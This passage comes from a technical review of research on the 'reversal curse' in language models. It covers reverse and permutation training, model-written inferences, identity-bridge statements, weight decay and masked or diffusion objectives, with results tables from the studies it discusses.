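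The bias may come from pretraining. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention people by name, 76.9% had a name as their subject. Lin and colleagues say that proving the link would require access to a model's full pretraining data or training a new model from scratch. They ruled out the length of names as the cause by repeating the experiment with names as long as the descriptions.

Several attempts to train the bias away failed. Training for 20 passes over the data instead of 3 did not help, and neither did adding worked multiple-choice questions about other celebrities. Training the model to fill in blanks let it answer open reverse questions about name-first facts, but its multiple-choice scores on description-first facts stayed near chance. Lin and colleagues suggest rewriting training documents so that names come first. By their own figures, this would help a model choose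 from a list but not answer open questions that start from the description.

### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun showed that an ordinary transformer can learn to reverse facts if each entity is represented by a single learned vector instead of a name. Using six pairs of inverse relations, they trained the model on both directions of every fact about one group of entities, and on one randomly chosen direction of each fact about another group. On the missing directions, models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When they gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and a surname, ordinary transformers scored 0.0%.

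They explain the difference as a binding problem, a term from cognitive science for the difficulty of joining pieces of information into one concept. In the lower layers, a transformer combines the tokens of a name in its input into a representation of that person. In the upper layers, it forms a representation of the person whose name it is about to output. Nothing makes the two representations of the same person match. After learning "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model has linked the input representation of Tom to the output representation of Mary, and it may not treat this Mary as the one in "Mary Stone's husband is", where her name is part of the input.

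Wang and Sun also blame interference between similar names, which they call entanglement. If two people activate overlapping sets of neurons, with activations α and β, then one training step of size η changes the representation a of the first person by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the loss and b represents the second person. The first term is the intended correction. The second is a correction meant for the other person, and it grows with the overlap αᵀβ.

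To test the first cause, they trained their alternative model, which predicts representations instead of tokens. It scored 0.86 in its shallowest form, but only 0.23 with 3 layers for reading names and 18 for processing facts. It also did worse when more people shared a first name or surname. Memory layers that keep similar names apart improved the scores considerably. Adding these layers to an ordinary transformer did not help, so the mismatch between the two representations seems to be the more basic obstacle.

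All of this is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where single-token entities did not help. This may be because the entities Zhu and colleagues tested never appeared at the start of a training sentence, while nearly all of Wang and Sun's did, in facts about other relations. Wang and Sun also trained for up to 3 million updates, while Zhu and colleagues trained for fewer than 20,000. But Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a next-token model on 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sentences about 1,000 entities, so each entity appeared often in both positions, and the model still scored near 0% on the missing reverses. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

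If the binding account is right, training on reversed text will improve a model's answers without joining the two directions into one piece of knowledge. Wang and Sun therefore look for a remedy in the network's design. They acknowledge that their design is far from ready for ordinary text. They had to specify where in the network the representations of people would form, and their memory layers assume that each person has exactly one name, which no one else shares.

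## Does training on reversed text remove the reversal curse?

Training on reversed text lets a model answer reversed questions about the facts in that text, but doesn't teach it to reverse other facts. The idea that word order in the training text might be decisive comes from an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch, so the experiment also tested the suggestion that the curse affects only facts learned in finetuning.

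### Finding a person from their attributes

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each person's biography began with their name and had one sentence per attribute. The models learned to answer forward questions, such as where Anya Briar Forger was born. The researchers then listed attributes and asked the models to name the person. For example, they asked who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

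The training data included questions like this, with their answers, for half of the people. For the other half, accuracy was close to zero, even when the models were given all six attributes and only had to produce a first name. Training on facts in both orders for 50,000 people therefore did not help the models answer questions about the rest. Writing five biographies per person, shuffling the sentences and starting every sentence with the full name also made no difference. Models about five times larger, trained on data about up to 5 million people, failed too.

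Allen-Zhu and Li then moved the name in some biographies, so that the text began "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gave the name in a later sentence or at the very end. Accuracy improved only with texts like these. They concluded that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and blamed left-to-right training. This conclusion is too strong, because the same kind of model, trained with the same objective, did much better once the name came after the attributes.

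Models can recall the preceding passage in some texts without training on reversed text. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous one only 0.8% of the time, but it could often give the previous verse of the Bible. It wrote down the number of the verse, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online texts, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents. *RECALL* (2025) describes a similar effect of repeated phrases, such as the title of a song. A small transformer trained on sequences of the form A, B, C, A could get from C back to B by first producing A, because the steps from C to A and from A to B both follow the order of the training sequence.

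### Four ways to reverse a sentence

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to reorder training text, since a web-sized collection is too large to rewrite by hand. In reverse training, a model is trained on each text in both normal and reverse order, with the two versions shuffled among all the others. It still learns by predicting the next token. The table shows the paper's four reversal methods applied to a shortened version of its example, "Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

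| Method | What stays intact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token reversal | Tokens | er eiff Pf Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
| Word reversal | Words | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
| Entity-preserving reversal | Names | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Tom Cruise |
| Random segment reversal | Chunks of random length | Lee Pfeiffer / Syracuse to Mary / born in / Tom Cruise was |

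The split of "Pfeiffer" into tokens is only an illustration, and the slashes stand for a marker that the program inserts between chunks.

The reversed text isn't English, but a model can distinguish it from normal text by its word order. The reversed sentence also trains the model to predict "Tom" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was", a prediction that the normal sentence doesn't train.

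After training on reversed text, the model has to apply what it has learned to ordinary English, for example to complete "The son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer is". If the reversal keeps names intact, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Tom Cruise" look the same in reversed and ordinary text. With word reversal, the model has learned to write "Cruise Tom" after "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so it must convert both names to complete the sentence.

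Golovneva and colleagues tested this with 10,000 pairs of invented entities with code-word names, as in "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42". The training set had every pair in forward order and also half of the pairs in backward order. The table shows a small transformer's accuracy on questions about the missing backward statements after 500 passes over the data.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
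|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random chunks of up to 2 words | 100.0% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random chunks of up to 3 words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.2% |
| Random chunks of up to 5 words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Word reversal nearly solved the task for two-word names but failed for five-word ones, presumably because longer names are harder to convert between reversed and normal word order. Reversing the order of random chunks worked perfectly when a chunk could be as long as a whole name, because the name then sometimes stayed in one piece.

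Results were similar for the biographies of the 100,000 invented people. When a question listed all six attributes, a model with standard training never gave the right full name, while one trained with entity-preserving reversal did so 99.0% of the time. The second model also answered more than 99% of forward questions correctly, so training on reversed text had not harmed its forward recall.

The model trained with word reversal could give 99.3% of last names but no full names. Entity-preserving reversal had the opposite effect, with only 0.3% of last names correct when the question asked for the last name alone. The results differed because each model had learned to produce the name in a particular order. Word reversal puts "Forger" first, whereas a model trained with entity-preserving reversal learns "Anya Briar Forger" and has to write "Anya Briar" before "Forger". The models had apparently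 learned a string of tokens that follows the attributes rather than a two-way link between the attributes and a person.

The biggest weakness was recalling a full name from a birth date alone, where every method scored 0.0%. Some people shared a birth date, but with 67,200 possible dates, a perfect model would still have been right about half of the time. Golovneva and colleagues explain that a reversed biography puts the name at the end, so the model learns to predict it from all the attributes together. Given three attributes, the model reached 87.8% accuracy after entity-preserving reversal. Reversing a whole document therefore doesn't reverse each fact in it separately, which matters because most web pages contain many facts.

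### Reversed text in pretraining and finetuning

Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on real text. The reverse-trained models processed one trillion tokens in both directions. The researchers compared these with a *compute-matched* model, trained on two trillion tokens in normal order, and a *data-matched* model, trained on the same one trillion tokens in normal order only. They tested the models on questions about celebrities and their parents, and on nine standard benchmarks of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

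| Pretraining | Parent to child, first answer | Parent to child, any of ten answers | Child to parent, first answer | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, compute-matched | 0.9% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 49.4% |
| Standard, data-matched | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 47.5% |
| Mostly word reversal, 5% entity-preserving | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 47.6% |
| Random segment reversal | 1.6% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 48.8% |

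Accuracy rose fourfold, from 0.9% to 3.6%, but the better model still got more than 96% of the answers wrong. The models also did badly from child to parent, which was supposed to be the easy direction, so they probably hadn't learned most of these facts at all. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a model can reverse a fact it has learned. Golovneva and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' small size and limited training, and report that accuracy on the reverse task was still rising when pretraining ended.

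On the standard benchmarks, random segment reversal scored 1.3 points above the data-matched model and 0.6 points below the compute-matched one. The researchers conclude that reverse training is useful when a developer is short of text rather than computing power. That may be right, but the data-matched model had half as many training updates. A fairer comparison would include a model that reads the same trillion tokens twice in normal order.

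Reversed text had a much larger effect in finetuning. The researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on facts about the fictional celebrities from the original reversal experiments. When the facts put the name first and the question gave the description, standard finetuning scored 0.0%, entity-preserving reversal 89.7% and random segment reversal 99.0%. When the facts put the description first and the model had to produce it from the name, the scores were 4.0%, 6.0% and 70.0%, respectively. Entity-preserving reversal helped little in this case because it keeps names intact but scrambles descriptions.

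### Reordering phrases

Reordering must keep descriptions intact, as well as names, if the model is to produce them. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a language model to split sentences into meaningful phrases before reordering them.

They first checked whether the difficulty was word order or a failure to recognize that "father" and "child" are inverse relations. They trained Llama 7B on 1,513 real parent-child pairs, using statements that varied the order of the names and the relation word separately. For example, "A's father is B" and "A is B's child" both put the child first. When the names came in the same order in training and in the question, accuracy was usually above 92%, even if the relation word changed. The exception was a model trained on "A is B's child" and asked for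 A's father or mother, since the statement doesn't specify which parent B is. When the order of the names changed, accuracy never exceeded 10%, whatever the relation word.

Permutation training presents each sentence with its phrases in original, reverse or random order, with equal probability. Tags mark the reordered versions. The table compares permutation training with standard training on three tasks from the original reversal experiments, including the instructions that put an answer before its question.

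| Reversed task | Standard training | Permutation training |
|---|---|---|
| Name from description | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Description from name (overlap with the right text, out of 100) | 19.7 | 83.9 |
| Answer to a question, after answer-first instructions | 3.0% | 87.0% |

The method reduced accuracy on the answer-first instructions in their trained direction from 100% to 90%. Accuracy on the reversed questions also depended on how the program divided sentences into phrases. It was 10% when the program cut sentences into single words and 52% when it used fixed chunks of five words. When Guo and colleagues reversed individual tokens in the parent-child statements, accuracy on the reversed questions stayed below 19%.

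Golovneva and colleagues object that permutation training has been tried only in finetuning on short sentences, and that its results depend on how another model divides those sentences. Their method divides text into random chunks, which avoids this dependence, and it did nearly as well on names.

### Reversals written by a model

A language model can write the reversed statements in ordinary English instead of scrambled text. Models easily reverse statements that appear in their prompt, so Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training documents, asked it to write down what follows from them, and added the results to the finetuning data.

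They used two kinds of prompt. One contained a single sentence and examples of what to write, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" for "trillips are taller than zax". The other contained the whole training set as background and an instruction to write out the consequences of one document, so that the model could also connect facts from different documents. The researchers then finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on the original documents plus the new text.

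On the fictional celebrities, the finetuned model had to give the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones. Standard finetuning scored near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always gave higher probabilities to names it had been trained to produce after a description. This supports the same explanation for GPT-3's zeros in the original experiment. Adding the written inferences made accuracy almost perfect, about as high as when the model had the whole dataset in its prompt. The added text also helped a smaller Gemini model on another dataset.

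The procedure resembles Owain Evans's suggestion that people avoid the curse by rehearsing facts in both directions. The original documents already imply everything the model writes, but finetuning is much more effective when the training text states those implications explicitly.

In one of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, standard finetuning did better than chance on reversed facts without any added inferences. The facts formed a connected structure of 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names. With real names, a model might learn "birds include eagles" and then be asked what eagles are. If it has also learned that eagles have wings, it may use that to connect them with birds. The researchers caution that this may be association rather than logical inference. Even so, the result suggests that the curse may be more severe for isolated facts than for a well-connected body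 of knowledge.

### Has the model learned to reverse facts?

Reverse training, permutation training and model-written inferences all put the tested fact into the training data in the direction of the question. The self-referring statements in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* don't contain that fact. A high score after reverse training shows that a model can store both directions and transfer knowledge from backward text to normal English, but not that it can work out one direction from the other.

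Golovneva and colleagues separated the effect of reversed pretraining from that of reversed finetuning. They took a model whose pretraining included a trillion tokens of reversed text and finetuned it on the fictional celebrities in normal order only. It scored 0.0% on reversed name-first facts and 0.3% on reversed description-first facts. When they also applied entity-preserving reversal to the finetuning text, the name-first score rose to 78.3%. A model with ordinary pretraining scored 85.0% after the same kind of finetuning. So reversed text helped only when it included the new facts themselves.

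The standard models in the code-word task failed in a similar way. They saw 5,000 pairs in both directions but scored 0% on the other 5,000, which they could have answered by working out that "has a feature" and "is a feature of" are inverses. Coda-Forno and colleagues got their near-zero result with even more two-way examples, on a benchmark introduced in *Latent learning* (2025). According to that paper, an eighth of the statements appear in the same training example as their reverse, so the models could see some of the pairs side by side.

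Despite these failures, transformers can infer a rule of reversal in some settings. Wang and Sun got ordinary transformers to do so when they represented each entity with a single vector. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), transformers with only two or three layers abruptly learned the logic of symmetric and inverse relations once the training data had enough examples of it. The remaining failures came mainly from word order, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues found for "father" and "child".

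It is also debatable whether reverse training changes the data or the objective. Predicting the next token of a reversed text is the same as predicting the previous token of the original, so training pushes up

log p(x_T) + log p(x_{T−1} | x_T) + … + log p(x₁ | x₂, …, x_T).

For a perfect model, this sum and the usual left-to-right sum would be equal, since both give the probability of the whole text, but a real network learns them separately. Token reversal could therefore work because it adds a second training objective. Lampinen and colleagues' method has no second objective. It adds only normal English sentences and trains on them in the usual way, so a change of data is enough to remove the curse for facts that the added text covers.

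Training only on backward text is not a solution. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to predict text from right to left. Given the ending "is the author of Harry Potter", a model produced "J.K. Rowling", and the researchers say that this resolves the reversal curse. One example is weak evidence, especially since many web pages must state this fact in both orders. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the larger model scored 39.1%, while a model of the same design trained on the same text from left to right scored 57.3%.

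### What it costs

Training a model on every text in both directions doubles the number of tokens it processes. To stay within a fixed computing budget, the developer would have to halve the amount of original text, as Golovneva and colleagues did in their compute-matched comparison.

Preparing the text takes extra computation. Finding names in a trillion tokens took so much that Golovneva and colleagues used entity-preserving reversal for only 5% of their reversed pretraining text. Reversing random chunks doesn't require finding names, but it helped less on the parent-to-child questions. Permutation training doesn't increase the number of training tokens, since each sentence appears in only one order at a time, but a 13-billion-parameter model first had to split up the sentences used to train a 7-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues' method requires a model to write new text for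 every document, and their broader prompt also includes the rest of the training set each time. This is practical for a small collection of documents but hardly for the web.

Much of the reversed training text would be unnecessary, because the web already states many common facts in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues expect the curse to persist mainly for the many facts that appear rarely or only once, and developers have no simple way to identify those facts beforehand.

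## Can a model learn the reverse without seeing it?

Reversed text helps a model only with the facts that the text covers. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Xutao Ma, Yixiao Huang and colleagues (2026), describes an attempt to teach a model reversed facts without including them in the training data. The researchers added statements that map a person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. They took the idea from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), which applies it to two-hop questions. These statements contain no information about who married whom, but training on them changes the model's final weights.

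### A one-layer model of marriages

The theory covers a one-layer transformer and N married couples, with the wives in a set A and the husbands in a set B. The training set gives the husband of every wife, and the model is tested on the wife of every husband. The relations are "husband" (forward), "wife" (reverse) and "name", an identity relation that maps each person to themselves.

A question consists of a person s and a relation r, and the model attends equally to both. Leaving out a constant factor, the score of a possible answer y is

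score(y | s, r) = W[y, s] + W[y, r].

W is the product of two smaller sets of weights, the output and value matrices, which training adjusts separately. Ma and colleagues also assume that the vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband", so W[y, wife] = −W[y, husband]. "Name" amounts to a "husband" step and a "wife" step that cancel, so it adds nothing to the score.

Many different matrices answer all the training questions correctly, and they disagree about the questions that training leaves out. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, worked out which of them gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, favours. After long training, the direction of W (its entries up to a common factor) tends towards a solution of this problem:

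minimise ‖W‖⁎, subject to score(right answer) − score(wrong answer) ≥ 1 for every training question and every wrong answer.

Here ‖W‖⁎ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix stretches its input along one of several perpendicular directions. A matrix that repeats one pattern in many places has few large singular values, so keeping the nuclear norm small favours weights that reuse patterns. The proof only shows that training approaches a point meeting the usual conditions for a minimum, while Ma and colleagues' theorems describe the minimum itself.

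### Two couples

Suppose Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. With only these two facts as training data, the solution is the following matrix, with a row for each answer and a column for each input.

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Bob | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
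| Dan | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The block at the bottom left, from wives to husbands, holds the forward facts. For "Alice's husband", Bob scores 0.58 + 0.17 = 0.75 and everyone else scores −0.25. The reverse facts would have to be in the block from Bob and Dan to Alice and Carol, which contains only zeros. To answer "Bob's wife", the model subtracts the last column, which gives Alice and Carol 0.17 each and the two men −0.17. Both women outscore the men, but Alice, the correct answer, only ties with Carol. Ma and colleagues prove that, with any number of couples, the right wife never scores higher than the other wives.

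Adding a statement like "The name of Alice is Alice" for each of the four people changes the solution.

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Carol | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1.00 |
| Bob | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| Dan | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

For "Bob's wife", Alice now scores 0.86, Carol 0.42, Bob −0.14 and Dan −1.14. The model answers correctly, although no training statement had Bob and Alice in that order. Alice's lead over Carol is 0.44, less than half the lead that training enforces for the facts it covers. A second theorem shows that, with the identity bridge, the right wife scores higher than every other person for any number of couples.

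To see why this happens, take the difference within each block between the entry for the matching person and the entry for the other one. With forward facts alone, training fixes only the bottom-left difference, at 1, and leaving the other three at zero is cheapest. The bridge statements require the top-left and bottom-right differences to be at least 1 as well:

| | From wives | From husbands |
|---|---|---|
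| To wives | 1 | ? |
| To husbands | 1 | 1 |

If the missing number is 0, this small matrix has a nuclear norm of about 2.24. If it is 1, the rows are all the same and the norm is 2. Gradient descent therefore tends to fill the gap with a positive number. It stops at 0.44 because a higher score for Alice, given Bob, makes it harder to fit "The name of Bob is Bob".

The argument depends on training the output and value matrices separately. A model with a single table in their place, as in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, can represent the same answers, but gradient descent minimises the sum of the squared entries instead and leaves untrained differences at zero. Huang and colleagues compared the two versions on a related task with 80 invented subjects. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices generalised.

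### The same inference as "lives in Japan, speaks Japanese"

Ma and colleagues show that, in their model, the bridge turns reversal into out-of-context reasoning, which language models can already do. This means drawing a conclusion from separate training texts that are not in the prompt. For example, a model trained on the facts that Jone lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan, might then output that Mike speaks Japanese. The reversal task has the same form if "Alice's husband" and "Bob" are treated as two subjects that share a name, as Jone and Mike share a country.

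| Role | Languages | Marriages |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Jone lives in Japan | The name of Alice's husband is Bob |
| Training | Jone speaks Japanese | The wife of Alice's husband is Alice |
| Training | Mike lives in Japan | The name of Bob is Bob |
| Test | Mike speaks Japanese | The wife of Bob is Alice |

Huang and colleagues tested this kind of inference on five pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They finetuned the models on where invented people live and, for a fifth of those people, which language each one speaks. For the other people, the models almost always ranked the right language first among ten candidate answers.

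The models also drew unfounded conclusions. When the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, or countries with programming languages, the models usually still ranked the matching answer near the top. For example, a model might infer from where Raul lives that he codes in Java. The mechanism picks up whatever pattern the training examples share, so it is closer to association than to logic. It may be enough for a model to infer that if A is married to B, B is married to A, but it doesn't stop the model from reversing relations that only hold in one direction.

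### Finetuning a language model

Ma and colleagues then finetuned a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on two tasks, one about husbands and wives and the other about parents and children. According to the latest version of the paper, the model answered up to 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. The abstract in the programme of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the older figure of 40%.

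The plain bridge from the theory did not work on this model. In an earlier version of the paper, where both tasks reached nearly 40%, the researchers compared three sets of training statements about husbands and wives. They phrased each statement as a question and answer, and tested the model by asking for "the name of Bob's wife".

| Training statements for each couple | Reversed questions correct |
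|---|---|
| The husband of Alice is Bob. The name of Alice is Alice. The name of Bob is Bob. | 0% |
| The husband of Alice is Bob. The name of Alice is Alice. The husband of Bob's wife is Bob. | 6% |
| The same as in the row above, and: The name of Alice's husband is Bob. | nearly 40% |

With the plain bridge, the model learned to copy whichever name followed the words "the name of", so it said that the name of Bob's wife was Bob. It learned this shortcut within a few training steps with all three sets, and with the first set it never stopped using it. "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" only restates the forward fact, but it counteracts the shortcut because copying "Alice" gives the wrong answer.

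Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names. The model got 100% of the reversed questions right when the "names" were numbers of one or two tokens, such as "34", but only 7% with longer names, such as "Annaliese". This fits Wang and Sun's results for single-vector and two-token entities. The theory doesn't cover this difficulty, since each person in it is one token.

In the earlier version, reverse accuracy stayed at zero for about 300 training steps while the model learned to predict the later tokens of the answers. It started getting whole names right only after that. The loss on the reversed questions hardly fell as accuracy rose, which means that even when the model answered correctly, the right name was often only slightly more probable than its competitors. As a result, accuracy went up and down during training. The researchers tried six learning rates and three strengths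 of weight decay to find the best combination, so 50% is what careful tuning can achieve, and a developer should not expect it on a first attempt.

No one appears to have published a reproduction on a larger model. Huang and colleagues' experiments show that models several times larger can do the underlying kind of inference, but they did not involve reversal. Every conclusion also came from a set of five possible answers, which is easier than picking one wife out of a long list of names.

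### Does the training data really leave out the reverse?

Ma and colleagues describe their method as the first to break the curse in autoregressive language models without reversing the training data or changing the architecture or objective. This is right in the narrow sense that none of the training statements in the table puts Bob before Alice, so the model cannot have learned the answer by predicting "Alice" after "Bob". But the method includes some help with the reverse relation.

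In the theory, the help comes from assuming that "wife" is the exact negative of "husband". The inverse relation is therefore built in, and the model has to learn only the facts. If "wife" had its own unrelated vector, no training statement in the two-couple example would affect that vector, and the model would treat "Bob's wife" like "Bob's name". Bob would then score 0.86 and Alice −0.14, which is the same wrong answer that the finetuned model gave when it copied names.

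Ma and colleagues defend the assumption as an idealised picture of what models learn in pretraining. They cite the well-known result that the word vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" land close to "queen". It is reasonable to expect a pretrained model to have learned how "husband" and "wife" are related, since texts about other couples use both words, but the assumption is stronger because it makes the two vectors exact opposites. The link to out-of-context reasoning holds for any pair of vectors, provided the vector for "name" is the average of those for "husband" and "wife". Under that condition, every bridge statement also trains the model on part of "wife".

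Some bridge sentences use the reverse relation explicitly. The paper's example, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", contains the word "wife" and trains the model to produce "Alice" at the end. It does not reveal whom Alice married, since one could write it about any married woman without knowing her husband's name. The finetuning experiment used the mirror image, "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob". The test question differs from this sentence by little more than the word "name" in place of "husband". The model therefore had to supply the missing name, but it had already been trained on most of the question's wording, including the phrase "Bob's wife".

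The hidden-word experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that a model may need practice in producing Alice's name. Identity statements provide that practice without pairing the name with Bob. But practice alone is not enough, since the same team's next-token models had plenty and still failed.

A developer would gain little from this recipe in practice. To write "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob", a program needs data showing that Bob is somebody's husband and that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". If it also has the forward fact that Alice's husband is Bob, it can just as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice", which the model will learn more reliably. The recipe also assumes that each relation is one-to-one, so "The child of Ann's parent is Ann" is misleading if Ann has a brother.

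The experiment matters more for whether the curse is intrinsic, because it contradicts Kitouni and colleagues' claim that the failure is inherent in next-token prediction. The failure on long names leaves open whether better data could close the rest of the gap or whether the network's design is an obstacle.

### Inferring parents from sons and daughters

Models in a separate experiment scored much higher without any identity statements. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Dong-Kyum Kim and colleagues trained transformers with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. The training data included every fact about husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings for half of the families, but left out who was whose father or mother for the rest. The models could work out the missing facts, for example by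 combining "B's son is C" with "A's husband is B" to conclude that C's father is B.

They trained 27 models with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, which discourages a model from memorising each fact separately. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. Those with a weight decay below 1.0 consistently failed on the missing parents. At higher settings, the outcome depended on the random starting point. Some models got nearly all of the missing facts right, while others still showed the reversal curse.

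This fits the theory of the one-layer model. Weight decay penalises the squared entries of the output and value matrices, and for a given product of the two matrices, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the product's nuclear norm. Strong weight decay should therefore push a model towards weights that reuse patterns, although no one has proved this for 12-layer models like Kim and colleagues'. Ma and colleagues also used fairly strong weight decay in finetuning, between 0.25 and 0.35.

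The family task was easier than answering who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Everyone in a family shared a middle and last name, which the question included, so the model only had to choose among ten first names. The training data also contained only family relations, with 500 complete families to learn the rules from. Nobody has shown that weight decay this strong would be practical when pretraining a model on ordinary text, where many facts are isolated and the model has to memorise them one by one.

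## Do other training objectives avoid the reversal curse?

Training a model to fill in hidden words, instead of always predicting the next one, greatly reduces the reversal curse but does not eliminate it. The training texts can keep facts in their original order, so such experiments separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

### Filling in hidden words

In masked training, the model has to predict hidden tokens from the rest of the text. BERT, an early model of this kind, learned from texts with 15% of their tokens hidden. Such a model can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas the causal mask in an autoregressive transformer stops each position from using later words. When the name in a name-first fact is hidden, the model has to predict it from the words that follow, which trains the reverse direction.

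Lv and colleagues compared the two objectives on name-first facts about Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities. They finetuned GLM once to predict the next token and once to fill in hidden stretches of text. They also used a method they call BICO to adapt Llama to learn from hidden words.

| Model | Finetuning objective | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
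| GLM 2B | Hidden text | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM 10B | Hidden text | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama 13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

GLM learned to fill in hidden text during pretraining, but after next-token finetuning it scored 0% when tested in the reverse direction. The objective that mattered was the one used when the model learned the facts.

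Before finetuning, Llama has only attended to earlier words. During finetuning, BICO lets it attend to later words too, and handles their unfamiliar positions by treating a word three places ahead, for example, as if it were three places behind. In about half of the training steps, the model predicts hidden words. The rest use next-token prediction, because without it the model had trouble ending its answers. After finetuning, Llama still generates text from left to right, so left-to-right generation does not prevent a model from answering in reverse.

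BICO failed on facts that put the description first. When the question gave the name, the method made the right description more probable, but the model hardly ever produced it. Lv and colleagues suspect this is because models have learned that each name can have many possible descriptions. Gains on more practical tasks were small. Llama 7B was trained on ordinary maths problems and tested on reversed ones, which give the answer and ask for a number from the original question. It solved 6.5% of the reversed problems with BICO and 5.3% without it.

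### How many words to hide

If the program hides each token independently at a fixed rate of 15%, it hides all of a five-token name about once in 13,000 times. When it hides only part of the name, the model can use the rest as a clue. If the program instead draws a new rate uniformly between 0 and 100% for each text, it hides the whole name one time in six.

In Kitouni and colleagues' experiments on pairs of invented entities, a model trained with a variable hiding rate scored 100% in both directions, while one trained with a fixed rate scored only 21% forward and 22% in reverse. They also asked for people's full names given only a birth date, the task on which every method scored 0% in Golovneva and colleagues' experiments with reversed text. With the variable rate, the model scored 68%, although with 10,000 invented people instead of 100,000. Random hiding may have helped because it sometimes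 leaves the date visible while covering the name and the other attributes. Learning the reverse took much more training, with accuracy still rising long after the model had reached 100% on forward questions.

Results on real text were weaker. Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages and asked about the facts in them. The variable rate gave 11% accuracy on forward questions and 7.9% on reverse ones, compared with 14% and 4.3% for next-token prediction. The gap between the directions shrank, partly because the model did worse on forward questions. The researchers explain that predicting any word from any selection of other words is much harder than predicting the next one.

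### Diffusion models

A model trained with a variable rate can also write text, and is then called a masked diffusion language model. It starts from a prompt followed by a row of hidden tokens and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, hides the others again and repeats the process until no gaps are left. For a text with a share t of its tokens hidden, the training loss is

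−(1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens),

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by t gives texts with few hidden tokens more weight per token.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that performs about as well as Llama 3 8B on many standard benchmarks. They tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking it for the next line or the previous one.

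| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

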